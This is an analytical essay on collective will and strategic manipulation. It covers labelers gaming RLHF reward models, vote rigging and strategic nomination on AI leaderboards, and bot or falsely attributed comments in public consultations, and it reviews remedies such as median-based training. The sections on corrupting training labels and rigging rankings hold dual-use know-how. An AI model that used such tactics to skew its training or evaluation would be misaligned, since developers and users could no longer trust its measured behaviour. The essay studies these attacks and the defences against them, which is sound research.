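A permissive proceduralist might accuse a conditional proceduralist of inconsistency. Proceduralists hold that a majority's preference for B over A does not make B the real will in the compromise case, because the group never adopted head-to-head voting. Yet the conditional proceduralist rejects legal vote buying by appealing to control and equal access, standards the group may never have adopted either.

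Her best reply is that head-to-head voting is a way of choosing the winner, whereas her conditions apply to how people took part. Swapping the names of all the options would not change whether those conditions were met. Similarly, someone can discover that a signature on a contract was forged without judging whether the contract was a good one.

Theories that allow no independent test of a result also need conditions of this kind. John Rawls thought that any principles of justice people agreed on in fair circumstances would be fair because, as Monaghan explains, the fairness passes from the circumstances to the agreement. Even on that view, the theory needs a standard for fair circumstances that does not depend on the agreement.

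The reply is less convincing on the question of who is entitled to vote. In Florida in 2016, about 1.5 million citizens could not vote because of felony convictions. Donald Trump won the state by 112,911 votes. Monaghan cites an estimate that 35 per cent of such citizens would vote in a presidential election, or about 525,000 people in Florida. If roughly 61 per cent of them had voted for Hillary Clinton and the rest for Trump, she would have won the state.

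If "entitled" means entitled under the law, the exclusion does not affect whether the result was Florida's will. If it means entitled as a matter of justice, the conditional proceduralist needs a theory of who ought to have a vote. No procedure can supply that theory, because people must decide who takes part before they can use the procedure. She should admit that she relies on a moral standard from outside the procedure, though that standard does not tell her who should have won.

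It also doesn't fit every group. Shareholders can buy more votes by buying more shares, yet few people deny that the company has made a decision when its shareholders vote. The conditions about control and equal access make sense for groups whose members are supposed to decide as equals. Other groups can have a will too, but obeying it has to be justified on other grounds.

### Whether a tactic is ever open to all

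The condition that tactics be open to all looks impossible to meet. In the 2000 US presidential election, Nader's supporters could gain by voting for a less preferred candidate with a better chance of winning, while Bush's and Gore's supporters could not. In Britain, older and richer voters respond more to tactical incentives than younger and poorer ones. If the condition requires everyone to have the same chance of gaining from tactics, no contested election meets it, because each voter's chances depend on what the others want.

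A version requiring only that the rules allow everyone to use the tactic would be far too weak, because people without money gain very little from a law that lets everyone buy votes.

A better version of the condition can allow tactics that rely on what the procedure gives to everyone and exclude those that rely on advantages from elsewhere. Compromising, burying and vote trading require a vote, which the procedure gives to every participant. Vote swapping also requires a willing partner. Vote buying requires money, and a false poll works only for someone the public believes.

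Honest advertising is a problem for this version because it also costs money. The conditional proceduralist could point out that advertisers only offer reasons, which each voter remains free to reject, but a campaign that can afford to reach everyone still has an advantage over one that cannot. She probably has to accept that very unequal campaign spending weakens the claim that a result is the will of the whole group.

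She can avoid rejecting every election by asking how the disadvantages are distributed over time. Monaghan imagines a legal system that reaches the right result in 90 per cent of cases but whose mistakes fall mostly on one part of the population. Members of that group can fairly ask why they should obey it, even though it is reliable overall. A voter has a much weaker complaint if she is slightly less skilled at tactics or badly placed in one race. Her complaint is stronger if people like her can hardly ever use the tactics that decide elections. In cases between these, people who accept all three conditions may still disagree about whether a result was the group's will.

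## Strategic feedback in the training of AI systems

Companies that train AI systems also combine many people's preferences, though they seldom call it voting. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare two answers to the same request and mark the one they think is better. Developers use these choices to fit a *reward model*, a program that gives higher scores to the kinds of answers people tended to pick. They then train the AI system to produce answers that score well.

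A *labeler*, someone who marks an AI system's answers during training, may want the finished system to be stricter, or friendlier to her own politics. She can mark answers dishonestly to get that result, much as a voter can rank candidates dishonestly.

### Pooled comparisons as a Borda count

Developers usually pool everyone's comparisons without recording who made them. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that a reward model trained on pooled comparisons ranks answers as a voting rule called the Borda count would, by the average share of comparisons each answer would win against the others. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs, and a reward model flexible enough to give any answer any score.

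Labelers therefore have the same incentive as Borda voters to bury. If the five voters in the burial case were labelers, the two who favour B could put it on top by marking C as better than A, although that comparison does not include B.

Pooling feedback can go wrong even if everyone is sincere. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company that trains an assistant for college applicants on its customers' feedback. Most customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The trained assistant mentions the grant less, which helps the majority slightly and badly hurts students who need the money. Comparisons record which answer people prefer but not by how much, so no method that uses only comparisons can always rank answers by average satisfaction. Lehtinen's argument about intensity applies here, since the poorer students have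 the strongest reason to insincerely rank answers that replace the grant information low, and the assistant might be better if they did.

### What one strategic labeler can do

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies methods that keep each labeler's choices separate. In its model, a labeler's satisfaction with an answer depends on features such as length or politeness, and she gives each feature a fixed weight. She receives a fixed set of comparisons, and the developers estimate her weights from her choices. The developers want the system that gives labelers the highest average satisfaction, while each labeler wants the system that satisfies her most.

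A label records only which answer a labeler chose, but developers can estimate how strongly she prefers it by assuming that people choose more consistently when they care more. If answers a and b give her satisfaction u(a) and u(b), the standard formula for the probability that she picks a is e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b)). If a gives her 1 point more satisfaction than b, she picks it 73 per cent of the time, and if it gives her 3 points more, she picks it 95 per cent of the time. A labeler can therefore exaggerate her preference by choosing more consistently than she naturally would.

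One of their proofs uses an example with two labelers, one who cares only about brevity and one who cares only about politeness. Answer A scores ½ on both features, while answer B scores ¾ for brevity and 0 for politeness. If both label honestly, A wins by a total of 1 to ¾. If the first labeler marks answers as though politeness annoyed her as much as brevity pleased her, her estimated satisfaction with A drops to 0, and B wins by ¾ to ½. She then gets ¾ instead of ½, and the other labeler gets nothing. Because she already prefers B to A, she only had to exaggerate the gap between them, not reverse her ranking.

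The damage can be far greater. Suppose ten labelers value accuracy and would each get about 1 point of satisfaction from answer A and none from answer B. An eleventh would get nothing from A and 0.01 from B. B is also full of bullet points, which nobody cares about. If the eleventh labels as though she valued bullet points ten times as much as each of the others values accuracy, B's estimated total satisfaction slightly exceeds A's. Choosing B then reduces the labelers' actual total from about 10 to 0.01.

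Kleine Buening and colleagues used an example of this form to prove that one strategic labeler can, in the worst case, make the result almost arbitrarily bad. The example is very contrived, since the eleventh labeler needs to know a great deal about the others and gains almost nothing from the manipulation. A developer could also prevent this outcome by limiting the weight given to any one person's apparent enthusiasm. But the proof establishes that a method can fail badly even when nearly everyone is honest.

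### The price of a strategy-proof method

Developers might respond by looking for a strategy-proof training method. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that, with *k* labelers, any such method loses at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the achievable satisfaction in the worst case. That is 80 per cent with five labelers and 99 per cent with a hundred.

The proof treats a training problem as an election in which the candidates are the possible answers to a single request. Every labeler values her first choice at 1, her second choice at just under 1, and every other answer at almost 0. A strategy-proof training method would then be a strategy-proof voting rule, so by the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem it must either always follow one labeler or choose between only two answers.

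Suppose the method always follows the first of five labelers. She likes A best and B almost as much, while the other four like B best and A least, so the method picks A. If each labeler's satisfaction is measured from 0 to 1, A gives a total of 1, while B would have given nearly 5. Now suppose the method can choose only A or B. If all five labelers love C and think A and B are worthless, they get almost nothing.

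Choosing at random does not help. The five labelers might each have a different favourite but share a second choice. If the developers then draw one labeler and follow her, the total is again 1, although the shared second choice would have given nearly 5. Under Gibbard's later theorem about lotteries, strategy-proof methods can mix such draws with choices between fixed pairs. But with enough possible answers, at least one is always hardly ever chosen from the fixed pairs, and that answer might be the shared second choice.

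In these examples, the method loses so much because it fails to choose a compromise that almost everyone would like. Real labelers may not have preferences like these, so the theorem doesn't predict how much a strategy-proof method would lose in practice. It also doesn't settle, for a proceduralist, what the group wills. But it shows that a developer who wants the ballots-cast view and the sincere-ballots view to give the same answer may have to accept a system that serves its labelers poorly.

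### Taking the median

The theorem allows for any preferences, but better methods exist when preferences have a simpler structure. Suppose five people want a chatbot to have strictness levels of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, and each likes a level less the further it is from her own. If the developers use the mean of the reported levels, honest reports give 4. If the last person reports 10 instead of 6, the mean rises to 4.8, which is closer to what she wants.

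If they use the median, the result is 4 when everyone reports honestly and stays at 4 when she reports 10. She can move it only by reporting less than 4, which would make the chatbot less strict. With the mean, the group's will is 4 on the sincere-ballots view and 4.8 on the ballots-cast view, whereas with the median it is 4 on both.

Kleine Buening and colleagues built a training method on this idea. It estimates each labeler's weights separately and takes the median weight for each feature. Because the estimates are uncertain, it chooses the system that does best under the most pessimistic values consistent with the data. If the developers knew everyone's reported weights exactly, no labeler could gain by misreporting. With real data she may gain a little, but the guaranteed limit on her gain roughly halves when the number of comparisons quadruples.

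The method assumes that satisfaction depends on known features in the simple additive way described above, that each labeler's comparisons cover the whole range of systems that might result, and that the developers can adjust each feature without affecting the others. They can then push each feature as far up as it will go if its median weight is positive, or as far down if it is negative. This is in effect a majority vote on each feature between more and less, so labelers achieve nothing by exaggerating.

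That last assumption often looks unrealistic. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on a public dataset in which some raters had judged answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. They then tested the models on pairs of safe and harmful answers to prompts designed to get past a chatbot's safeguards. The model trained only on helpfulness preferences rated the harmful answer higher 52 per cent of the time. The model trained only on harmlessness did so less than 4 per cent of the time, but it was no better than chance at identifying the more helpful answer to an ordinary request. The guarantee no longer holds if more of one feature tends to mean less of another.

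The median also doesn't reflect how much people care. If three in every five labelers give a feature a weight of −1 and the other two give it +4, the mean is +1 and the median is −1. Adding more labelers in the same proportions changes neither figure. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that their method approaches the best possible system as the numbers of labelers and comparisons grow, but this can hold only if preferences are distributed evenly enough for the median to approach the mean. More labelers also make the estimates harder to combine. If a developer doubles the number of labelers, each must make four times as many comparisons to keep that part of the error bound constant.

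### Labels that show only direction

In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) found that more strategy-proof methods are available when a system chooses between two options each time and satisfaction is assumed to depend additively on known features. Developers can then settle each choice by a separate vote, and labelers have no reason to misreport as long as support for an option never counts against it. Another strategy-proof method is to follow a randomly drawn labeler. This requires no actual lottery, because developers can train a single system that has the same effect on average, or comes as close to it as they like.

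If the system faces the same mix of choices in use as the labelers did in training, ordinary RLHF has the same average effect as drawing a labeler at random for each choice and doing what she would do. Whether labelers can manipulate it depends on what their labels reveal. If each labeler always picks the option she prefers, her labels show only the direction of her preferences, and RLHF on the pooled labels is strategy-proof. If she picks it more often when she cares more, she can gain by exaggerating, and she has no best report because a stronger exaggeration always helps her a little more.

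This result is compatible with the earlier finding that pooled labelers can gain by burying, because the two concern different systems. Siththaranjan and colleagues had in mind a system that searches all possible answers for the highest score, so a labeler who falsely marks C above A can help B to the top. In the model of Wojtowicz and colleagues, the same lie makes the system choose C over A more often, which is the opposite of what she wants. Their result is also compatible with the (*k* − 1)/*k* theorem, whose proof needs several possible answers to one request. A chatbot picks its words from countless possibilities, so the more reassuring result probably describes chatbots less well than programs that choose between two options, such as which of two patients gets a kidney.

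Following a random labeler can still be very bad for the group if a few people care intensely about something and most people mildly prefer the opposite, as with the Pell Grant. When Wojtowicz and colleagues tested this approach on real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers, it lost only a limited share of the achievable satisfaction. The data on chatbot answers came from 2,387 people. The strategy-proof method, RLHF and even the method that maximised total satisfaction each left some of them worse off than a system that chose at random would have.

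### Questions with a right answer

Labelers sometimes judge facts instead of stating preferences, which makes other remedies available. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) studies a navigation company that asks drivers whether a road is congested and later learns the truth from sensors. The company gives more weight to drivers who have been right before, and each driver wants as much weight as possible.

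A crude scoring rule encourages exaggeration. Suppose a driver reports the probability of congestion. She gets full weight if her report is within 0.2 of the outcome (1 for congestion, 0 for none), half weight if it is within 0.5, and no weight otherwise. If she thinks congestion is 60 per cent likely, her expected weight is 0.3 if she reports 60 per cent and 0.6 if she reports 80 per cent.

Hao and Duan instead reduce each driver's weight according to the square of her error. The same driver's expected squared error is 0.24 if she honestly reports 60 per cent and 0.28 if she reports 80, so she now does best by reporting honestly. They proved that, averaged over time, the company's estimates become at least as good as those of its most accurate driver. The median can remain worse than that driver's estimates indefinitely because it gives the best-informed driver no extra weight.

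The median therefore works well for choosing a level of strictness but poorly for finding out about traffic. The accuracy method has the reverse limitation, since no sensor can measure how strict a chatbot ought to be. For questions whose answers nobody can check, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes payment schemes that make truthful answers worthwhile, though Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical.

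### Evidence about real labelers

Documented cases of labelers misreporting to steer an AI system seem to be few. Kleine Buening and colleagues raise the possibility that labelers might do it to spread views they favour. Hao and Duan cite two cases of strategic misreporting from neighbouring fields, though neither was an attempt to change how an AI system behaves. Some weather forecasters have overstated the chance of rain, apparently to gain influence, and many workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, have lied in screening questions to get better-paid work.

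There is better evidence that labels are unreliable for reasons other than strategy. In an experiment in *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), people compared unfamiliar texts and failed to notice 91 per cent of the times the experimenter secretly swapped their choice. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined two datasets and found that removing the least consistent labelers reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 per cent of prompts.

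This is a problem for the sincere-ballots view, which requires each person to have an actual ranking. If a labeler would defend either answer if told she had chosen it, there may be no sincere label for her to give. A ballots-cast proceduralist at least has a definite set of labels to count, but must explain why a result based partly on such choices deserves any respect.

Wu also corrupted labels deliberately, and had to alter between one-sixth and one-third of them to halve the reward model's signal. This suggests that a few dishonest labelers would usually do little damage, unlike the eleventh labeler in the worst case above. But the corruption barely changed the reward model's score on the standard accuracy test, so a developer who relied on that test might not notice a large organised group of dishonest labelers.

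### Hired labelers and ordinary users

Hired labelers are like the prize judges whose organisers told them to rank on merit. The company tells labelers what to judge, so a conditional proceduralist will say that a strategic label breaks that instruction and takes advantage of colleagues who follow it.

She may also doubt that the labelers were deciding anything. A rater who thinks a chatbot should refuse a certain request must still mark the more helpful answer if the company asked for that. Even honest labels may therefore not show how the labelers want the system to behave. The result is closer to a company decision based on their answers than to their collective will. If the company presents them as representing the public, as Kleine Buening and colleagues assume, a strategic labeler also misrepresents people who never took part.

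A permissive proceduralist can reply that the company offered two buttons and accepted whichever the labeler pressed. Breaking the instruction may be a reason to fire her, but it doesn't change what the procedure produced. This reply is weak if the company checks labels and discards those that ignore the instruction, because a label then counts only if it follows the instruction. The reply is stronger if the company pays for all labels without checking them.

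Companies also collect comparisons from ordinary users, as when ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two answers and asks which she prefers. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, point out that users know their own questions best but have no incentive or duty to judge consistently, whereas a company can monitor the people it hires. Cai and Li propose generating the two answers with a stronger and a weaker model. If a user picked the stronger model's answers no more often than chance, the company would treat her as inattentive and drop her labels.

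That may be a sensible way to remove unreliable evidence, but it would be a strange way to run a vote. The company might mistake a careful user with unusual tastes for a careless one and exclude her for disagreeing with the majority.

A user who clicks strategically breaks no serious rule, since at most she has answered a casual question dishonestly. The conditional proceduralist instead doubts whether users control their input in the relevant sense, because they seldom know what their ratings do. Someone who clicks on an answer because it is shorter may not know that she is helping to shape the next version of the system. The few who do know can use tactics that the rest have never thought of.

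It is also unclear whether the users have adopted any voting rule. An and Du note in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) that common training methods implement particular voting rules, often the Borda count, even when their designers mean to stay neutral. If neither the users nor the designers chose the Borda count, a proceduralist has little reason to call its result the users' will, even if no one clicked strategically.

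The permissive proceduralist may answer that many voters could not explain the rule that elects their representatives, and that users accepted the company's terms. But those voters know they are voting and roughly what for. A developer that wanted its users to decide something could tell them they were deciding it and ask what they wanted.

### Model leaderboards

Public leaderboards rank AI systems by similar comparisons. A visitor to a site such as LMArena types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. The site combines the votes into a ranking, which can affect a developer's publicity, funding and sales.

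Researchers have known for some time that such rankings can be manipulated. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) used about 1.7 million past votes from LMArena, then called Chatbot Arena, and found in simulations that hundreds of new votes could improve a model's position. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) simulated developers who enter several copies of the same model and benefit from whichever ranks highest. With one extra copy, some models rose by seven places or more. The gains were larger on leaderboards with fewer votes for each pair of models, where luck affects the ranking more.

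In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues connected these weaknesses to the Borda count, which most leaderboards in effect use. They tested three kinds of manipulation on a public dataset of over 100,000 LMArena votes on 55 models.

| Manipulation | What changes | Largest rise in rank |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic voting | People vote against their real preferences, including in contests between other models | 20 places |
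| Strategic nomination | Someone enters extra models that help the favoured one | 15 places |
| Strategic prompting | People ask questions that suit the favoured model, then vote honestly | 15 places |
| Nomination and prompting together | Both of the above | 45 places |

Strategic votes equal to less than 2 per cent of the total were enough to raise many models by two or three places. Models just below a cluster of close rivals were the easiest to move up.

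Fleisig and colleagues did not try to manipulate any live ranking, and their main results on strategic voting assume that voters can tell which models they are judging. LMArena's main text leaderboard has more than five million votes, so moving a model there would take many more votes than on a smaller leaderboard, though the number needed seems to grow only in proportion to the leaderboard's size. The researchers also mention a continuing dispute over whether, and how much, LMArena's pre-release testing arrangements favoured some developers.

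They suggest verifying voters, looking for people whose votes always help the same model, and giving equal weight to different types of question as defences. They also tested a points scheme adapted from elections in Nauru, in which a first place earns 1 point, a second ½ and a third ⅓. They cite research that found strategic voting and nomination effective in Kiribati, which has used the ordinary Borda count, but much less effective in Nauru. On the leaderboard data, the scheme reduced the largest gain from strategic nomination from 15 places to 8, but the average gain stayed at just under three.

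Leaderboard voters supply evidence about quality. The site asks for their votes because many honest answers help people judge how good the models are, not because anyone is entitled to a say in which model is best. The conditional proceduralist can object that a strategic voter ignores the site's request for her real preference. Readers who rely on the ranking have a more serious complaint, as they would if someone had falsified a product test.

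In strategic prompting, every vote is sincere and each person controls her own. The sincere-ballots view therefore gives no reason to object, and the conditional proceduralist has little reason to unless the site restricts what people may ask. But the ranking can mislead badly, because good evidence requires representative prompts as well as honest votes. If a model does unusually well in Hungarian, for example, many honest votes on Hungarian prompts will make it look better than it is for nearly everyone who doesn't use Hungarian.

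A permissive proceduralist can reply that a leaderboard is also a contest. If the rules allow a developer to enter ten versions of a model, doing so is no worse than a runner easing off in a heat, and the organisers should change the rules if they dislike the result. This is a reasonable view of who deserves first place, but someone choosing a model for her own work wants to know how well it will answer her, which the contest's rules cannot determine.

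## Fake and organised submissions in public consultations

Governments often ask for comments on a proposal before they adopt it. In the United States, the Administrative Procedure Act requires most agencies drafting a regulation to accept written data, views or arguments from interested people. Agencies must consider every relevant submission, according to *Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments* (2021), a recommendation from ACUS, a federal body that advises on procedure. But the Act does not require them to consider how many comments they receive, as Marcum and Paine note in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* (2026). British consultations are also a way to gather input, according to Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Industry Responses to Public Consultations in the UK*.

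Unlike a vote, a consultation has no adopted rule that turns the responses into a decision, so a proceduralist has no reason to call the majority's answer the collective will.

Submissions can still affect what officials do. An argument that a proposed rule contradicts an existing law is equally good whoever sends it, but a nurse's account of her patients is useful only if she is real and telling the truth. If officials or journalists look at the totals, even a form with one box ticked and no comments has some influence.

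### Why a headcount is not a decision

In a late 2023 consultation on smoking and vaping, the UK government asked the public whether limits on vape flavours should also cover liquids without nicotine. More respondents said no (47.2 per cent) than yes (40.9 per cent), but the government's *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* (2024) announced that ministers would still seek the power to restrict those flavours. The same document cited the responses as support where they favoured the government's plans.

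Another question offered three ways of restricting vape packaging. The mildest got 35.8 per cent, the middle one 18.2 and the strictest 46.1. The government called the strictest option the most popular, which it was by plurality rule. But if everyone who chose the mildest option ranked the middle one second, the middle option would beat the strictest by 54 per cent to 46 in a head-to-head vote. If everyone who chose the strictest option also ranked the middle one second, it would beat the mildest by 64 per cent to 36. The question asked which option would be most effective, so people may not have been saying which one they wanted.

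Officials sometimes treat a consultation as a vote. In 2018 the European Union asked whether to stop changing the clocks twice a year and received 4.6 million responses, most of them from Germany. After a large majority said yes, Jean-Claude Juncker, then president of the European Commission, said that people wanted the change and the Commission would act on it. Anyone who expects officials to react like this has a reason to inflate the number of responses on their side.

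### The bot responses on disposable vapes

The British vaping consultation received 118,756 responses. The health department classified 90,835 of them as coming from *bots*, programs that submit forms automatically, and analysed the remaining 27,921. Nason Maani and Anna Gilmore examined the episode in the journal *Tobacco Control* in October 2026. According to the University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026), no earlier peer-reviewed study had documented bot interference on this scale in an official health policy consultation.

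Almost all the bot responses opposed restrictions on disposable vapes. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026), 90,833 of them answered only three questions, and none included written comments. If the department had counted every response, 81.3 per cent of respondents would have appeared to oppose restrictions, but 79.6 per cent of the responses it accepted supported them.

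The department said the data in the rejected responses did not fit the path a person would take through the form by hand. Many were duplicates, sent at high frequency from a few internet addresses. The department has not disclosed its exact methods. Maani and Gilmore asked for the full data under freedom of information law, but the department refused to release the technical details, so they could not check the classification.

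Nobody has publicly established who sent the responses. Maani and Gilmore thought the pattern suggested a coordinated campaign and noted that the tobacco industry had organised mass submissions before, but they said they could not identify a source or sponsor from the evidence. *The Guardian* called the senders AI bots, but Maani and Gilmore do not say what technology the senders used, and a simple script could have ticked the same few boxes thousands of times.

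Showing that a response was automated does not prove that it was false. A campaign website could ask real people for their opinion and then submit the official form for them. Those responses might also arrive in bulk from a few addresses, without following the usual path through the form. There is no evidence that this happened here, and 90,000 genuine supporters would probably have left some public trace, but outsiders cannot rule it out without the technical data.

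A department spokesperson said its controls "worked effectively in this case". They seem to have caught a crude attack, but nobody knows how many subtler fakes they missed.

Even if every accepted response was genuine, the 79.6 per cent is not a good estimate of public opinion. People aged 35 to 54 made up almost half of the individual respondents but about a quarter of the population. Only 248 of the 27,025 individuals were under 18, although vaping by children was one of the consultation's main subjects.

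The government also set aside some views from real people. It required all respondents to disclose any links to the tobacco industry, and 307 disclosed links. Of these, 64 per cent supported restrictions on disposable vapes. Under an international treaty on tobacco control, the government reported the group's views but gave them no weight in deciding policy. That would be indefensible in an election, where a tobacco worker has the same vote as anyone else, but it is easier to defend in a consultation, because officials are entitled to discount advice from people with a financial interest in the policy.

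### An inflated counter and borrowed names

Until September 2026, anyone could inflate the comment totals on regulations.gov, the website where most US agencies collect comments (Marcum and Haddad, 2026, *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*). A user who attached a file could say that it contained comments from more than one person or organisation and enter any number up to 999,999, which the site then added to the public total. When Marcum and Haddad tested this on a proposal from the Bureau of Land Management, the total rose from 310 to more than a million by the next day.

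The question had a sensible purpose, since one letter may represent thousands of trade union members, but nobody checked the answers. Journalists reported that a proposal on federal research grants had drawn 500,000 comments. Marcum and Haddad put the true number at just over 164,000.

The agency that runs the site removed the question on 4 September 2026 and rewrote the description of the total a few days later, but it did not correct the old figures. A notice about the airworthiness of one type of aircraft still shows 656,575 comments received and 4 posted. Marcum and Haddad cannot prove that someone inflated that number, but they could think of no other explanation. A large gap between comments received and comments posted is not always suspicious, because some agencies post one copy of a form letter to represent thousands.

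Inflating a counter gives officials nothing more to read. Using someone's name without permission is more serious, because it attributes a comment to a real person who did not make it. In August 2026 Bloomberg examined nearly 12,000 comments supporting a proposed US rule on 401(k) plans, the retirement accounts that many American employers offer. According to Raw Story's *Trump's 401(k) overhaul deluged with fake MAGA fawning* (2026), the comments followed five templates, and some bore the names of people who had died. Reporters tried to contact dozens of the other people named and found five cases in which people said that they or their relatives had not sent the comment. They also asked more than two dozen organisations who was behind the campaign, and none said it knew.

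Five disowned comments do not prove that all 12,000 were false, and the reporters did not publish a rate for the whole set. More than 30,000 comments opposed the rule, so opponents had a clear majority whether or not the supportive comments were genuine. In the vaping consultation, by contrast, the suspect responses would have reversed the apparent majority.

The largest known case dates from 2017, when the US Federal Communications Commission proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from favouring some traffic over the rest. It received about 22 million comments, and in 2021 the New York Attorney General reported that nearly 18 million of them were fake. A campaign funded by the broadband industry produced about 8.5 million of the fake comments, most of them supporting repeal. The campaign had paid marketing firms to find people who would agree to have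 comments submitted in their names, but most of the firms fabricated their consent. The Attorney General did not find that the broadband companies knew about the fraud, but did find that the campaign had ignored clear warning signs.

A further 7.7 million comments, which supported net neutrality, came from one 19-year-old college student who used software to submit them under invented names. This is a reason for caution about the vaping case, because it shows that large numbers of one-sided responses need not come from an industry.

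### Four kinds of submission

People often use "fake comments" to mean several different things. A *false input* has no real person behind it, comes from someone not entitled to take part, or uses someone's name without consent. Form letters sent by real people and comments that real people write with the help of AI are not false inputs. An exaggerated comment comes from a real person but overstates what they think or know.

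A consultation does not produce a collective will, so the three proceduralist positions apply to the narrower question of whether a submission should count as one person's view in a tally of opinion.

| Submission | Permissive | Sincerity-requiring | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| False input | Does not count if the rules ask for real people | Does not count | Does not count |
| Form letter from a real person | Counts | Counts if she agrees with it | Counts |
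| Comment drafted with AI | Counts, unless banned | Counts if it matches her view | Counts if she read and approved it |
| Exaggerated view | Counts | Only her actual view counts | Counts, unless she was asked for an accurate answer |

Everyone can reject the false inputs in these cases, but some more easily than others. The regulations.gov form accepted any number a user typed, so a permissive proceduralist has to treat the wording of the question as a rule, even though the site never enforced it. Some of the people named on the 401(k) comments may have sincerely supported the rule, but they never submitted those views. A proceduralist who requires sincerity therefore has to add that people must choose to take part, which is the conditional proceduralist's point about control.

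An agency that refuses to count a fake comment as a person's view can still consider its content. If someone uses an invented name to point out a real error in the agency's cost estimate, the agency should correct the estimate. But it should give no weight to an invented nurse's account of her patients.

Form letters attract suspicion mainly because so many arrive. A British consultation on plain cigarette packaging received 668,433 responses, and all but 2,444 came from organised campaigns. Free Press, a US group that campaigned for net neutrality, argued in 2021 that agencies must not treat mass comments from the public like fraudulent ones. That seems right, because someone who signs a letter she agrees with controls her input as fully as someone who votes for a party without writing its manifesto.

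It is less clear how much weight such letters deserve. An author at the Center for Progressive Reform, a US think tank, has argued that agencies should take mass comments more seriously as expressions of what the public wants. Such comments are evidence that many people care. But 10,000 copies of one letter contain only one argument, and they are better evidence of how well a campaign can reach its supporters than of what everyone else thinks. An agency can reasonably answer the argument once and report the number of signatures separately.

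A large number of responses does not by itself prove fraud. When some people suspected bots behind 18,480 responses to a European consultation on taxing vapes, a writer in The Critic, a British magazine, rightly replied that people respond when a proposal affects their daily lives. The writer's other argument, that professional bot operators would have produced far more responses, is weak because anyone who wanted to avoid detection would keep the number believable.

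AI makes it harder to tell these kinds of submission apart. A person who struggles with formal English can use a chatbot to explain how a rule would affect her, which may bring in people whom consultations usually miss. If she reads the comment and endorses it, she is still its author in the sense that matters to a conditional proceduralist. If she clicks a button on a campaign's website and never sees the text, she has chosen only which side to support. If the chatbot invents an experience for her, that part of her comment is false no matter who sends it.

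Organisers can also use AI to disguise a form letter. ACUS recommends software that finds duplicates, which would easily group the five templates in the 401(k) case. A campaign that asked a chatbot to reword its letter for every supporter would defeat simple versions. Each comment might still come from a real person who agreed with it, so the headcount would be accurate, but officials would think thousands of people had reached the same conclusion independently. The conditional proceduralist can accept the signatures and still object that the organisers hid something relevant. A simple remedy would be to make campaigns declare themselves, as the British government did with links to the tobacco industry.

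Exaggeration does little harm to a simple count, because someone who mildly opposes a ban but claims to be outraged still adds only one to the total against it. It matters more when officials try to find a middle position. Suppose a retailer needs six months to prepare for a new rule and campaigners want it to take effect at once. If officials choose the midpoint, an honest request gets her three months. If she asks for eighteen, she gets nine, and the campaigners cannot counter this because they have already asked for no delay.

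A retailer who asks for more time than she needs is like a house seller who asks for more than she would accept. A permissive proceduralist will see no problem with this. A conditional proceduralist can agree if the retailer is stating what she wants, because everyone else can bargain too. But if officials asked how long she needs, and she invents a cost or a delay to support her request, she has given false evidence to people who asked for accurate information. Officials can limit the damage by asking for receipts or contracts, much as a company can check traffic reports against sensors.

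### Public input to AI developers

AI developers have also begun to ask the public how their systems should behave. Participants can propose or assess general rules, unlike hired labelers, who only compare answers.

In 2023 Anthropic, which develops the AI system Claude, ran such an exercise with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit. About 1,000 American adults took part, recruited by a survey company to resemble the US population in age, gender, income and region. The organisers also screened them for some familiarity with AI. People in other countries had no say, although many of them use Claude.

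Participants used Polis, a website where people write short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on each other's statements. They wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers removed statements that were hateful, nonsensical, irrelevant, repetitive, badly written or technically infeasible. They then selected widely supported statements, merged similar ones and reworded them as principles for training an experimental model.

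Removing statements is a form of agenda control. Removing nonsense is harmless, but "technically infeasible" leaves room for judgement, and a developer has a stake in what is judged infeasible. Publishing the criteria helps, but publishing every rejected statement with the reason for its rejection would help more, because participants could then challenge the decision.

The selection method was designed to find agreement between people who usually disagree. Polis sorts participants into groups whose members tend to vote alike. A statement's score is roughly the share of each group that agrees with it, multiplied together. If 80 per cent of one group and 70 per cent of another agree, the score is 0.8 × 0.7, or 0.56. A statement therefore scores low if one group supports it and another opposes it.

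This prevents a large faction from dictating the result, but it could give a small, organised one a veto. Suppose the two groups have 500 members each, and 100 newcomers arrange in advance to vote against the statement. Overall support falls only from 75 per cent to 68. But if the software puts the newcomers in a group of their own, where support is about 1 per cent, the score drops from 0.56 to less than 0.01. The newcomers could block almost any statement this way, but they could not get their own adopted, because the other groups would vote against them.

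In the 2023 exercise, the main defence against such a group was that people could take part only if the survey company invited them, so an organisation could not send its members. This protection depended on the company's checks, because people volunteer to join survey panels, usually for money, and one person may try to open several accounts. Those checks will become more important as AI systems get better at filling in surveys.

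Other developers have used similar methods. Also in 2023, Meta and researchers at Stanford University brought together about 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States to discuss how AI chatbots should behave. In 2025 OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world to judge its models' answers, and compared their judgements with its written rules for the models. It adopted some of the rule changes that these judgements suggested and rejected others.

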